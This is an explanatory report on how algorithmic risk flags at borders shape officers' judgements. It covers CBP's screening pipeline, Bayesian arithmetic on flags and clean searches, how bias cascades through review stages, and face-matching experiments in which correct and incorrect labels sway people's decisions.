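# Confirmation bias in border and security officers who act on algorithmic risk flags, and how flags carry over between encounters

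## What an officer sees when a traveller is flagged

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. At a border, that belief often comes from a computer. Before an officer has asked any questions, the screen may show that a traveller resembles someone on a list, that her trip fits a pattern linked with smuggling, or that a colleague elsewhere wants her stopped. A flag is any label that marks a person for extra attention, such as a score, rating, list match or alert.

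Agencies intend a flag as a reason to look more closely at a traveller. But it may also affect which questions the officer asks, how they interpret a hesitant answer, and how much evidence they need to clear the traveller. The inspection leaves a record, which a later officer may treat as a fresh reason for suspicion.

### From booking to secondary inspection

The American procedure is the easiest to follow, because US agencies publish privacy assessments of the databases they use. Ana Marques, an invented traveller, is a Portuguese engineer flying from Lisbon to New York for a trade fair. She made the trip once before, four years ago, when an officer picked her at random for a longer check and found nothing wrong.

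Portuguese citizens need no visa for a short visit, so Marques applies online for permission to travel. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects arriving travellers, screens such applications with its Automated Targeting System, which draws on a few dozen government and commercial databases. According to CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the system compares people's details with lists, including outstanding warrants and the government's terrorist watchlist, a shared list of people that several agencies screen against. It also compares the details with rules, which are patterns CBP has drawn up from its officers' experience, past cases, trends in suspicious activity and raw intelligence.

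The airline then sends CBP its passenger list. Before the plane lands, CBP runs the names through police records and TECS, its main border database, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the TECS System* (2010). The search can turn up old violations, earlier crossings and lookouts, which are alerts that officials enter in a border database and that appear when the person next arrives. If Marques fits one of the rules, a CBP officer reviews the match. If the officer confirms it, a note that she may need further inspection goes into TECS under her name before any officer has met her.

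Some carriers use CBP's face-matching service to check passengers' identities against the passenger list, according to CBP's *Facial Comparison for APIS Compliance Test*, a notice renewing that voluntary trial. On arrival, a newer process called enhanced passenger processing automatically photographs people as they approach. Officers then receive alerts with passengers' details before those passengers reach the passport check, Fox News reported.

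At the booth an officer scans Marques's passport, asks why she has come and compares her answers with what the screen shows. CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the U.S. Customs and Border Protection Unified Secondary* (2020) describes an automatic search at this stage for "derogatory" information, the agencies' term for information that counts against a person. The screen may also show previous encounters with the authorities. The officer can admit her or send her to secondary inspection for longer questioning or a search. Officers have wide discretion and need no suspicion to refer someone. They may do so because of an alert or a problem with a document, because they think it wise, or at random.

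If the booth officer refers Marques, the reason for the referral and that officer's remarks appear automatically on the screen in the secondary area, with her photograph and personal details. The secondary officer reviews the remarks, interviews her, runs further searches, and records the inspection as positive or negative. A supervisor must agree to a refusal of entry or any other adverse immigration decision. The officer records the inspection in TECS whatever the outcome.

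The second officer learns the first officer's reason for the referral before forming any view of the traveller. CBP presented this sharing as a protection, saying that an officer in secondary who can see what the booth officer saw can verify the referral and so reduce false positives (people flagged who do not have the trait the system looks for). That works if the second officer tests the referral, but an officer who interprets the interview in light of the first officer's remarks does not give a fully independent opinion. At some ports, one officer carries out both stages.

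European border guards follow much the same order. They search the Schengen Information System (the alert database shared by countries in Europe's passport-free area), Interpol's register of lost and stolen travel documents, and national databases, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). They send doubtful cases to a second-line check, the EU's name for secondary inspection. An online permit called ETIAS will add screening before the journey. The Commission's president has announced it for 2027 without a firm date, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* (2026), and border police will still check permit holders on arrival.

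In October 2026, East Midlands Airport opened a corridor where British passport holders walk past cameras without showing a document, according to the law firm Withers' commentary *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026). Systems of this type can identify a person, assess the risk and choose an action within seconds. An officer posted beside such a corridor presumably meets few travellers other than those the system has stopped, and so learns of the flag before forming any impression of the person.

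### The kinds of flag

All of these labels can reach the officer on the same screen, but they mean quite different things.

A list match means that Marques's name, birth date or passport number resembles an entry on a list. It should count against her only if she is the person listed and the listing was right. The officer can check the first condition by comparing details, but usually has little evidence for the second beyond the listing itself, and may not know how old the listing is. CBP acknowledges that information compiled from many sources may be stale or wrong and that this risk "cannot be fully mitigated", although corrections made in the source databases reach the targeting system almost immediately. CBP also found that the system was keeping its copies for 15 years regardless of the source database's own limit. The agency defends long retention on the grounds that a terrorist may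 visit several times before an attack, so the danger becomes apparent only over repeated trips.

A face match means that two photographs appear to show the same person. The software may compare a photograph of Marques with the one in her passport, or search for her face in a large collection. For travellers who already raise a national security concern, CBP can send a photograph to the FBI, whose software returns a ranked list of up to three candidates from its booking photographs. CBP says there is no "match rate", because the FBI only supplies candidates and CBP decides whether any of them is the traveller. The officer sees the candidates ranked by likeness but, on this description, gets no figure for how often the top candidate is the right person. To address this, CBP trains officers in face comparison and requires them to use other information as well.

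A rule-based rating means that the traveller's data fit a pattern. She may have no record of any kind. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, described the targeting system as associating each person with a level of risk. By 2017 CBP was stating that only cargo, vehicles and vessels receive scores, and that a traveller either matches a rule or does not. A bare match avoids the false precision of a score, but it does not indicate how strong the suspicion is or how many harmless people fit the same rule. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects to the whole method because it selects people by their resemblance to a group and not by anything they have done.

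Unlike rules, machine-learned scores rely on patterns that software derives from past data. Diane Sabatino, then acting head of field operations at CBP, spoke in the podcast *Securing the Border* of using machine learning "in our targeting models", so the 2017 description may not cover every tool now in use. One such tool is the Passport Anomaly Model, which picks out passports that might need further examination. CBP gave the news site FedScoop a technical description of the model with nearly everything blacked out, including the performance figures. According to FedScoop's *Customs and Border Protection says AI model cards are ‘law enforcement privileged’*, the one page left readable lists the passport number, issue date, date of birth and issuing country as the model's indicators. It also describes 64 separate passport models that combine logistic regression (a standard method for estimating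 probabilities) with other statistical techniques. A flag from this model therefore means that the numbers and dates in a passport look unusual, but an officer could easily take it as a judgement about the traveller.

The model was still on the department's list of AI uses in January 2026, when CBP reported 83 uses, 49 in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Contractors built most of the tools in an earlier departmental list, and only 16 per cent of those entries gave performance figures, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Commercial products can be opaque even to their makers. The chief data scientist of Travizory, a Swiss company that sells passenger-risk software, told Lighthouse Reports for *Computer says no fly* that how the software reaches its decision "is kind of a mystery". The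 input data may also be wrong. Lighthouse Reports spoke to a Dutch activist whose booking records listed flights he had never taken and left out some that he had.

A deception score is supposed to show that the traveller is lying. According to Migration Information Source's *As Governments Build Advanced Surveillance Systems to Push Borders Out*, the EU-funded trial system iBorderCtrl gave the officer a risk number that the traveller could not see, and nobody outside knew how officers weighed it. Unlike the other flags, a deception score is about whether to believe the traveller's answers, which is what the officer is there to judge.

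An officer can easily mistake the last kind, a lookout typed in by an official, for a computer's finding, because it appears on the same system as warrants and fingerprint results. It records a colleague's opinion, perhaps a good one, that the traveller was worth stopping. According to CBP's *TECS Platform*, some TECS records contain free text, and users in many federal, state and local agencies can enter records. The officer at the booth may not know who entered the lookout, what evidence it was based on or whether the matter has since been settled.

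### How a flag can change a judgement

Suppose that the anomaly model has flagged Marques's passport and that the passport is genuine.

One officer asks her only about the passport. When she hesitates over the name of her hotel, the officer takes this as a sign that her rehearsed story is failing, and does not look up the trade fair, which lists her as an exhibitor. This is confirmation bias, because the flag has changed both what evidence the officer looks for and how the officer interprets it.

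Automation bias means following a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. For example, an officer might see plainly that Marques is the woman in the passport photograph, with shorter hair, but detain her because the system reports a mismatch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, describe the bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contrary information. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an AI-assisted labelling task. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from questioning a passenger, but the finding on effort suggests checking whether clearing a flag at a border takes more work than acting on it.

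Deference is simpler, because the flag changes the officer's decision without changing how the officer interprets the other evidence. An officer who is undecided about Marques hears her answers as any other officer would, but refers her because of the flag. This can be reasonable, since an officer should give a flag weight if it is good evidence. How much weight depends on the flag's error rate and how rare real offenders are. Deference becomes automation bias when the officer gives the flag more weight than these justify.

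Carry-over is the effect of an earlier flag, or of the record it produced, on a later encounter. Four years ago an officer chose Marques at random for secondary inspection. This time the officer sees that inspection in the record and assumes there must have been a reason for it.

Any of these can end in the same referral, so a researcher who records only the final decision cannot know whether the officer deferred to the flag or interpreted the traveller's answers differently because of it. To separate the two, the study has to measure something in between, such as which questions the officer asked or how credible each answer seemed. The difference matters because agencies commonly offer human review as the safeguard against a bad flag. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for instance, the entry for a social-media analysis tool that helps CBP pick travellers for inspection states that its output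 is never the sole basis for a decision. (The same entry lists testing and staff training as still in progress, although the tool has been in operation since January 2025.) Just Security, a law and policy site, published the objection that people's tendency to defer to automated outputs undercuts this safeguard. Confirmation bias would weaken it in another way, because the reviewer's other evidence would no longer be independent of the flag.

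### Why agencies use flags

Agencies justify flagging first by the number of travellers they must check. The European Commission expects the EU's new Entry/Exit System, which stores travellers' faces and fingerprints, to record about 300 million crossings a year, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). Eunews reported the Commission's claim that a check under the system takes no more than 70 seconds on average, while the airports' trade association puts it at up to five minutes. Even five minutes is little time to find out who somebody is. CBP says targeting lets staff concentrate on people who may pose a high risk, without reviewing every file by hand or interviewing everyone.

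The other argument for flags is fairness. Without flags, an officer may stop people because of their accent or skin colour, or because the shift has gone badly. IT Law Wiki's *Automated Targeting System* reproduces a passage in which DHS argued that its targeting system applies the same method to everybody to rule out unequal treatment. Amnesty International lists objectivity, consistency and better use of scarce resources among the usual arguments for such systems, but replies that there is remarkably little published evidence that they work. It adds that data about people reflect earlier discrimination.

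A fixed rule gives the same result for the same data, which no group of officers can guarantee, though a rule can also be consistently unfair. But this consistency applies only to producing the flag. Officers still use their own judgement to decide what to do next, with whatever prejudices they had before and now with a computer's apparent support. A fair test would therefore compare the errors of officers who see flags with those of officers who do not.

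Hardly anyone has run that test on serving border officers. It would need an agency's permission, real or realistic travellers, and knowledge of which flags were wrong, which agencies guard closely. CBP told FedScoop that disclosing its models' workings and weaknesses would help people evade them. In Britain, officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about AI in the immigration system, according to *New report* (2026), an announcement by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

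The evidence that flags bias border officers is largely indirect. Psychologists have given volunteers true and false labels and asked them to match faces or spot liars. This isolates the effect of the label but leaves out the training and consequences that come with an officer's job. Experiments with police, officials and cadets use participants who are more like border officers, but usually with written cases or simulations instead of real travellers. Studies of visa, detention and identity systems examine real decisions, though it is harder to establish what the same official would have done without the computer. Investigations and court cases can follow one flag through several agencies for years, but they come to light because something went wrong, so they don't show how often this happens.

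## How a flag should change a judgement, and how it goes wrong

An officer can give a flag too much weight only if there is a right weight to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, supplies one. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among people with the trait as among people without it. The formula is P(E | T) / P(E | not T), where E is the evidence, T is the trait, and the bar means "given".

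### What one flag is worth

Suppose that one traveller in 1,000 is a drug courier, and that a targeting rule flags 80% of couriers and 5% of everyone else. (These figures are illustrative, since agencies rarely publish real ones.) Among 100,000 travellers, the rule flags 80 of the 100 couriers and 4,995 of the other 99,900 people, so about 1.6% of flagged travellers (80 of 5,075) are couriers. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), which means it raises the odds that a traveller is a courier from 1:999 to 16:999.

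If this rule flags Ana Marques, the engineer flying to New York, she is still more than 98% likely to be harmless. Many people would guess much lower, because the rule sounds accurate and they can easily forget how rare couriers are. Psychologists call this mistake the base rate fallacy. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that the EU's screening of airline booking data would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. EU law relies on a human reviewer to catch these errors.

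The flag is still useful. A traveller the rule does not flag has roughly a 1 in 4,700 chance of being a courier, so a flagged traveller is about 75 times as likely to be one. An agency that can question only one in twenty passengers has good reason to start with the flagged ones.

At the interview, Marques hesitates over the name of her hotel. Suppose that couriers and honest travellers hesitate equally often. The hesitation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her chance of being a courier stays at 1.6%. But an officer who interprets the hesitation in light of the flag may give it as much weight as the flag itself. That multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 999, and the officer now feels about 20% sure that she is a courier. The officer has double-counted the flag, since the hesitation seemed incriminating only because of it, but would sincerely report two separate grounds for suspicion.

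*A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2021) expresses errors of this type as a multiplier on the likelihood ratio. In its example, a fingerprint analyst learns a suspect's race and wrongly believes that people of that race are twice as common among the guilty as they really are. The analyst's final odds are then double what they should be, even if the analyst compares the prints flawlessly. In the courier example, the multiplier is 16.

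### What a clean search is worth

The same calculation applies to later encounters. Suppose a secondary inspection catches 70% of couriers and never wrongly implicates anyone else. Couriers then pass 30% of the time and other travellers always pass, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and should lower the odds that the traveller is a courier.

| What the officer knows | Odds | Chance of being a courier |
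|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the base rate | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One flag | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
| One flag, counted twice | 256 to 999 | 20% |
| One flag and one clean search | 4.8 to 999 | 0.48% |
| One flag and two clean searches | 1.4 to 999 | 0.14% |
| One flag and three clean searches | 0.43 to 999 | 0.04% |

After three clean searches a flagged traveller is less likely to be a courier than a stranger picked from the queue.

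Marques has one clean search on her record, from the random check four years ago. Being selected at random isn't evidence either way, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the clean result should affect the estimate. It should lower today's probability from 1.6% to 0.48%. If the officer sees only the words "previously referred", her history is likely to raise the estimate instead. An officer who takes those words as doubling the odds gets 3.1%, more than six times the correct figure. One who treats them as equal to a second flag is back at 20%.

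A note that records only a past referral is hard to use, even for an officer who knows the arithmetic. A random referral that ended in a clean search has a combined likelihood ratio of 0.3. If the courier rule prompted the referral, the combined ratio for the flag and the clean search is 4.8. The same note could therefore justify lowering or raising the odds, depending on the reason for the referral and its outcome, neither of which the officer can see. If today's flag comes from the same rule applied to the same facts as last time, it is old evidence, and the officer should not multiply the odds by it again.

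These figures assume that the trait is stable and that the searches are independent, and neither is quite true. Someone honest four years ago may have become a courier since, so an old clean search lowers the odds less than a recent one. Searches may also miss the same things. If the 30% of couriers who get through all use a hiding place that officers never check, the second and third searches add nothing and the chance stays at 0.48%.

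CBP argues for keeping records because a terrorist may make several harmless visits before an attack. This implies that a clean inspection often misses the danger, which is a reason to move the likelihood ratio for a clean inspection closer to 1. Passing an inspection would count against the traveller, with a ratio above 1, only if dangerous people passed inspections more often than harmless ones.

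### From the flag to a guilty-looking traveller

Several psychological steps lead from a reasonable 1.6% to an unreasonable 20%, and researchers have studied each of them separately.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting figure on later estimates. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number had this effect. To test for anchoring in people working with AI, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The experts also gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones at a rate of about 7%.

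Psychologists often measure anchoring on advice by dividing how far a person moved their estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. An officer who puts Marques's risk at 2%, sees a displayed risk of 10% and settles on 6% has moved halfway. According to Rosbach and colleagues, moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view, but people move only about 30% of the way on average. Anchoring on a good flag can therefore be sensible. It is also closer to deference than to confirmation bias, since a pathologist can change an estimate without seeing the cells any differently.

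A one-sided search for evidence does change what people find. In 1978 Mark Snyder and William Swann published experiments in which volunteers had to find out whether a stranger was outgoing. The volunteers mostly chose questions about outgoing behaviour, and the answers made the strangers sound outgoing. An officer who asks Marques only about her passport does something similar.

A flag may also distort how an officer reads ambiguous evidence. Cuellar and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Itiel Dror and two co-authors tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. A colleague gave each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had previously declared a match, but said it came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a print to an innocent lawyer. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide and one stood by the match. The sample was tiny,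 and the examiners who changed their answers may have seen the ridges differently, or may have seen them the same way but deferred to what they thought everyone knew about the case.

Cuellar and colleagues also show how bias could change what an analyst sees. In a toy simulation, they compared a suspect's complete print with a crime-scene print missing a quarter of its area. The visible parts shared three features. An analyst who unconsciously filled the gaps from the suspect's print would count eight, although the two prints shared only five when both were complete. Half-heard answers and pauses leave similar gaps for an officer to fill.

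American law leaves officers plenty of room to do so. Barrett (2017), in *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, found that the factors courts accept as grounds for suspicion at the border often contradict each other, so nearly any set of circumstances can qualify. One appeal judge listed ten sets of contradictory factors. If an officer would count both nervousness and calm against a traveller, her manner has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any suspicion the officer attributes to it comes from something else.

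In the last step, the officer's expectation changes how the traveller behaves. Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation, where a person who expects something of another acts in ways that bring it about. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, put 104 psychology students into 52 pairs, each with an interrogator and a suspect. Half of the suspects were guilty of a mock theft and half were innocent. The researchers led half of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and the other half to believe that most were innocent. Combining these conditions gave four groups of 13 pairs.

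Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They were also more likely to judge their suspect guilty. Another 78 students, who were not told what the interrogators expected, then listened to recordings of the interrogator alone, the suspect alone or both. They judged suspects questioned by interrogators who expected guilt to be more defensive and somewhat more guilty.

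The abstract of *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* reports that interrogators' expectation of guilt had the strongest effect when the suspect was innocent. Kassin, in *On the Psychology of Confessions*, suggests this may happen because innocent people keep denying the accusation and the interrogator takes the denials as resistance.

The participants were students, with 13 pairs to a group. A border interview also rarely aims at a confession, so the pressure on a traveller may be milder. But the manipulation was close to a flag, because the interrogators had no evidence about their own suspect, only a statement about how many suspects were guilty. Prior certainty is not rare among professionals either. *I think you did it!* cites a study of 1,067 British police interviews in which the interviewer was sure of the suspect's guilt beforehand in 73% of cases.

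Behavioural confirmation is especially hard to correct afterwards because the traveller really does become defensive. A supervisor watching a recording of Marques's interview would see an evasive woman, and would need to watch the officer just as closely to understand why she was evasive.

### Telling confirmation bias from deference

Signal detection theory can partly separate confirmation bias from deference, which a count of referrals cannot do. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that in forensic comparisons, true matches and non-matches produce overlapping ranges of evidence, and the observer has to decide which range a given case came from. For travellers, the evidence is how suspicious each one seems. Liars seem more suspicious on average, but some honest people seem more suspicious than some liars. The officer refers everyone who seems suspicious enough to exceed a threshold.

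In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher films interviews with liars and honest travellers, attaches flags to the films at random, and shows them to officers. Without a flag, the officers refer 70% of the liars and 20% of the honest people. If a flag raises these figures to 85% and 37%, the result fits the pattern of deference, because the officers have lowered their threshold for referral but can still tell liars from honest people as well as before. The standard measure of discrimination, d′, which converts each percentage into a distance on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other, is 1.37 in both conditions. If the flag instead produces 75% and 55%, d′ falls to about 0.55. The officers have become worse at telling liars from honest people, as one would expect if they now read every hesitation as guilt.

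If a flag makes every traveller seem more suspicious by the same amount, officers perceive the travellers differently, but the test's figures look the same as if the officers had only lowered their threshold. Unchanged discrimination therefore doesn't rule out confirmation bias, although lost discrimination is good evidence that something beyond deference has happened.

Varying when officers see a flag helps researchers separate deference to the flag from its effect on how officers gather and read evidence. A researcher can show the flag to some officers before the interview and to others only after they have rated the traveller's answers. Officers in the second group can still defer to the flag, but it can't have affected their questions or ratings. Any extra effect in the first group must come from a change in how they gathered or read the evidence.

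Researchers can also measure the steps between expectation and judgement, as Kassin's team did by recording which questions the interrogators picked. Yang, Madon and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of a presumption of guilt on police guilt judgments*, asked people to rate a suspect's guilt and emotional state. Participants who presumed guilt gave higher guilt ratings, and their readings of the suspect's emotions statistically accounted for the effect. This suggests reinterpretation, although people who had already decided on guilt might have adjusted their emotion ratings to fit.

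Even a change of threshold alone does damage when other people rely on the result. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a signal detection model to data from a large accuracy study of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold the examiners used, a declared match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation cut that to about 250, and each further step of the same size roughly halved it again. The ratio falls because a lower threshold raises the rate of false matches, which start out very rare, by a much larger proportion than the rate of true matches, which are already common. Likewise, when an officer refers flagged travellers on slighter behaviour, each referral becomes weaker evidence about that behaviour, and a colleague reading the referral cannot tell.

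### How one error grows

*The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, a forensic science paper by Dror, Morgan and colleagues, distinguishes two ways bias spreads through an investigation. In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant information passes from one stage to the next. In a bias snowball, people influenced by that information add their own conclusions, which then influence others.

A cascade happens at the border when the booth officer, the secondary officer and the supervisor all see the same flag on Marques. It turns into a snowball when the booth officer adds "evasive about hotel", the secondary officer reads that remark and writes "inconsistent account", and the supervisor reads both. If the flag prompted both observations, the supervisor counts one piece of evidence three times, as a computer's finding and two officers' observations.

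Agencies usually rely on several stages of review to catch mistakes, which works much better when the reviewers' errors are independent. If each of three reviewers independently misses 30% of wrongful referrals, under 3% get past all three. If the same flag leads all three to make the same mistakes, the figure can stay at 30%. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) makes this argument about the justice system in general. It cites an Oregon court's 2024 decision to exclude testimony that a second examiner had verified a firearms comparison. The second examiner had known the first examiner's conclusion before starting.

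Small errors also multiply. In the model in *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2022), the final odds are the correct odds times the bias at every stage. If three officers each overstate the evidence against Marques by half, her odds rise by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times, and 1.6% becomes 5.1%, although no single officer has made a glaring mistake. The paper's simulations give a similar result for five analysts in a row, but Cuellar and colleagues chose the size of each bias and included no stage at which anyone corrects it. The simulations therefore show how fast bias would grow under those conditions, but are little evidence of how often the conditions hold. The preprint's abstract stated that minor early biases "lead to" large ones, which the published version softened to "can lead to".

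The effect of bias also depends on who holds it. *Whose Bias?* (2021) models a defendant, an investigator who gathers evidence and a judge who decides. A judge who leans towards guilt needs less evidence to convict, which always harms an innocent defendant. But an innocent defendant may prefer an investigator slightly too inclined to believe in guilt, because that belief changes how the investigator gathers evidence. This no longer holds if the investigator wants a conviction for its own sake. At the booth and in secondary inspection, one officer often both gathers the evidence and decides what it means, so a traveller can't count on a neutral judge to make up for a suspicious investigator.

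### Learning from the people searched

An agency finds out whether someone was a courier only if an officer searches them, so its choice of whom to search limits what it can learn. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same problem in insurance, where a company discovers fraud only in the claims it investigates. A model that learns from those claims alone can form a wrong idea of which claims are fraudulent and never correct it. Customs agencies have this problem too, because few inspect more than a small part of their traffic and the rest is never labelled. The system in *GraphFC* (2023), for example, ranks import declarations by predicted fraud and by the revenue an inspection might bring in, so that officers can inspect the most suspicious ones.

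Suppose two air routes each carry 100,000 passengers, including 100 couriers. An early version of the model happens to flag more passengers on the first route, so officers search 9,000 people there and 1,000 on the second. At a 70% detection rate, they find about six couriers on the first route and, in most years, one or none on the second. If the agency retrains the model with every unsearched passenger marked as harmless, the first route appears nine times as dangerous, and the next version sends even more officers there.

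Comparing finds per search avoids that mistake, since the rate is the same on both routes. It doesn't help with kinds of traveller whom officers never search. The insurance paper's remedy is to choose claims partly by chance, so that investigators usually examine high-scoring claims and occasionally examine low-scoring ones. Random inspections at a border serve the same purpose.

People also learn from selected cases. Dror gives the example of police officers who believe that black teenage boys are more likely to carry drugs. They stop more of these boys, find more drugs in total, and take this as proof. Cuellar and colleagues simulated an analyst who starts with a mistaken belief and treats every conviction as correct. When some convictions were wrongful in a way that supported the belief, the analyst still moved towards the truth, but far more slowly. An officer learning from such feedback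 might retire before correcting a mistaken belief.

Selection also makes bias harder to detect from outside. Fenton, Neil and Frazier (2020), in *The role of collider bias in understanding statistics on racially biased policing*, warn that data drawn only from police encounters can hide discrimination. If officers stop one group on strong grounds and another for little reason, the people stopped differ in more than group membership, and comparing how officers treated them after the stop may not reveal the discrimination. An audit of only the travellers in secondary inspection has the same weakness.

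### Where rational use ends

Defenders of flags can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a flag with a likelihood ratio of 16 and a true record of past smuggling are both evidence, and that an officer who ignored either would make worse decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a similar, persistent argument in forensic science that knowing the context of a case makes examiners more accurate.

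The reply is right about the officer's own decision. Suppose an officer orders a lengthy search only when the chance of finding a courier reaches 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. To justify the search, the traveller's behaviour would need a likelihood ratio of 111 if the officer started from the base rate, but only about 7 if the traveller had been flagged. An officer who follows Bayes' rule will therefore search flagged travellers on much weaker signs, and an observer who saw only that the officer needed less evidence might wrongly call it bias.

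The right threshold depends on how many suspects are guilty and how bad each kind of mistake is. In Thompson's model, where a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, examiners served justice best with a low threshold when 90% of suspects were guilty and with a high one when 10% were. In the courier example, 1.6% of flagged travellers are guilty. But a few extra questions do far less harm than a conviction, so a low threshold for asking them is easy to defend. A low threshold for detention or refusal of entry is much harder to defend.

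An officer stops using a flag rationally when it changes the weight they give to evidence it has no bearing on. Thompson sets out a test for this, taken from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Under the test, the officer should use extra information about Marques to judge her hesitation over a hotel's name only if it changes how often couriers, or honest travellers, would hesitate. A note that she has a stammer meets this test, but a match with a targeting rule ordinarily doesn't. The officer may count the match once, in the odds that she is a courier, and must then judge the hesitation as if the match did not exist.

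The choice of questions has a similar limit. A flag that casts doubt on a passport can properly lead an officer to ask about it, but the question tests the suspicion only if some answer would reduce it. Under Bayes' rule, if a hesitant answer raises the odds that the suspicion is correct, a fluent one must lower them. An officer who would put hesitation down to nerves and fluency down to rehearsal, and count both as suspicious, is no longer gathering evidence.

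Finally, an officer who relies on a flag can mislead the next officer about the reason for a referral. A forensic examiner who relies on the rest of the case may be right more often but still mislead the court, because the jury hears that evidence both directly and through the examiner's conclusion. Thompson calls this the "criminalist's paradox". Similarly, referring Marques mainly because of the flag may be the booth officer's best available decision. But if the officer writes "evasive" as the reason, the secondary officer will think the booth officer noticed this independently of the flag.

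All of these calculations depend on the flag's likelihood ratio, which officers seldom have. If the rule flagged 20% of harmless travellers instead of 5%, the ratio would be 4 and Marques's chance of being a courier would be 0.4%, but the officer's screen would still show "match".

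## Face-matching experiments with right and wrong labels

Researchers have measured the effect of computer labels on human judgement most directly in face-matching experiments. A volunteer decides whether two photographs show the same person. Because the researcher knows the answer, they can label some pairs correctly and others incorrectly, then count how many more mistakes people make when the label is wrong. This is much harder to do with judgements about a traveller's intentions.

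### The task and its likeness to passport control

An officer who compares Ana Marques with her passport photograph does much the same task as participants in these experiments, except that one of the faces is live. People who easily recognise their friends are often poor at comparing strangers' faces. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, put the average error rate in standard tests at 20% to 30%, even in good conditions. Professional experience may not help much. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite one study in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, and another in which German officers did better than novices but got worse the longer they had served.

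At an automated gate, software compares the faces first. An officer watches the results on a screen and can overrule them. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) point out in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that this arrangement assumes the officer can judge the faces independently of the displayed result. They add that one officer may have to watch up to seven gates at once.

### Labels that people could not ignore

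To test that assumption, Fysh and Bindemann showed students 210 pairs of faces, each with a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". Only 15 pairs showed different people, because impostors are also rare at borders. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. In the first experiment, the researchers warned 30 students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels. In the second, they told 30 other students to check each pair carefully before answering.

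| Instruction | What the pair showed | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even the students who were trying to ignore the labels made eight or nine more mistakes per hundred pairs when the label was wrong than when it was right. Among the students who were checking the labels, the difference was about 20 mistakes per hundred pairs. They caught fewer than half of the impostors in pairs labelled "same".

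A third group of 30 students saw no wrong labels until the last third of the pairs, and early feedback encouraged them to trust the labels. Their accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on pairs of the same person, and 39 points lower on pairs of different people. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that final block, so the 39-point figure is based on 30 answers. But an officer at a gate can also expect a long run of correct results followed by a rare mistake.

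One possible explanation was that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this explanation in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 volunteers, excluding 33 who misjudged photographs of celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels, another saw labels supposedly from a computer, and a third saw labels supposedly from a person. In the labelled groups, each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers and "different" for the other half.

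Volunteers mistook 25% of the pairs of different people for the same person when the label read "same", and 17% when it read "different". It made no difference whether they were told that the labels came from a person or a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people at this task (18%) than distrusted computers (8%). A lookout entered by a colleague might therefore sway an officer as much as a computer's match does.

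The labels shifted the volunteers' threshold for answering "same". Distraction would have made them worse at telling faces apart, but their discrimination (d′) was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" ones, and the margins of error overlapped.

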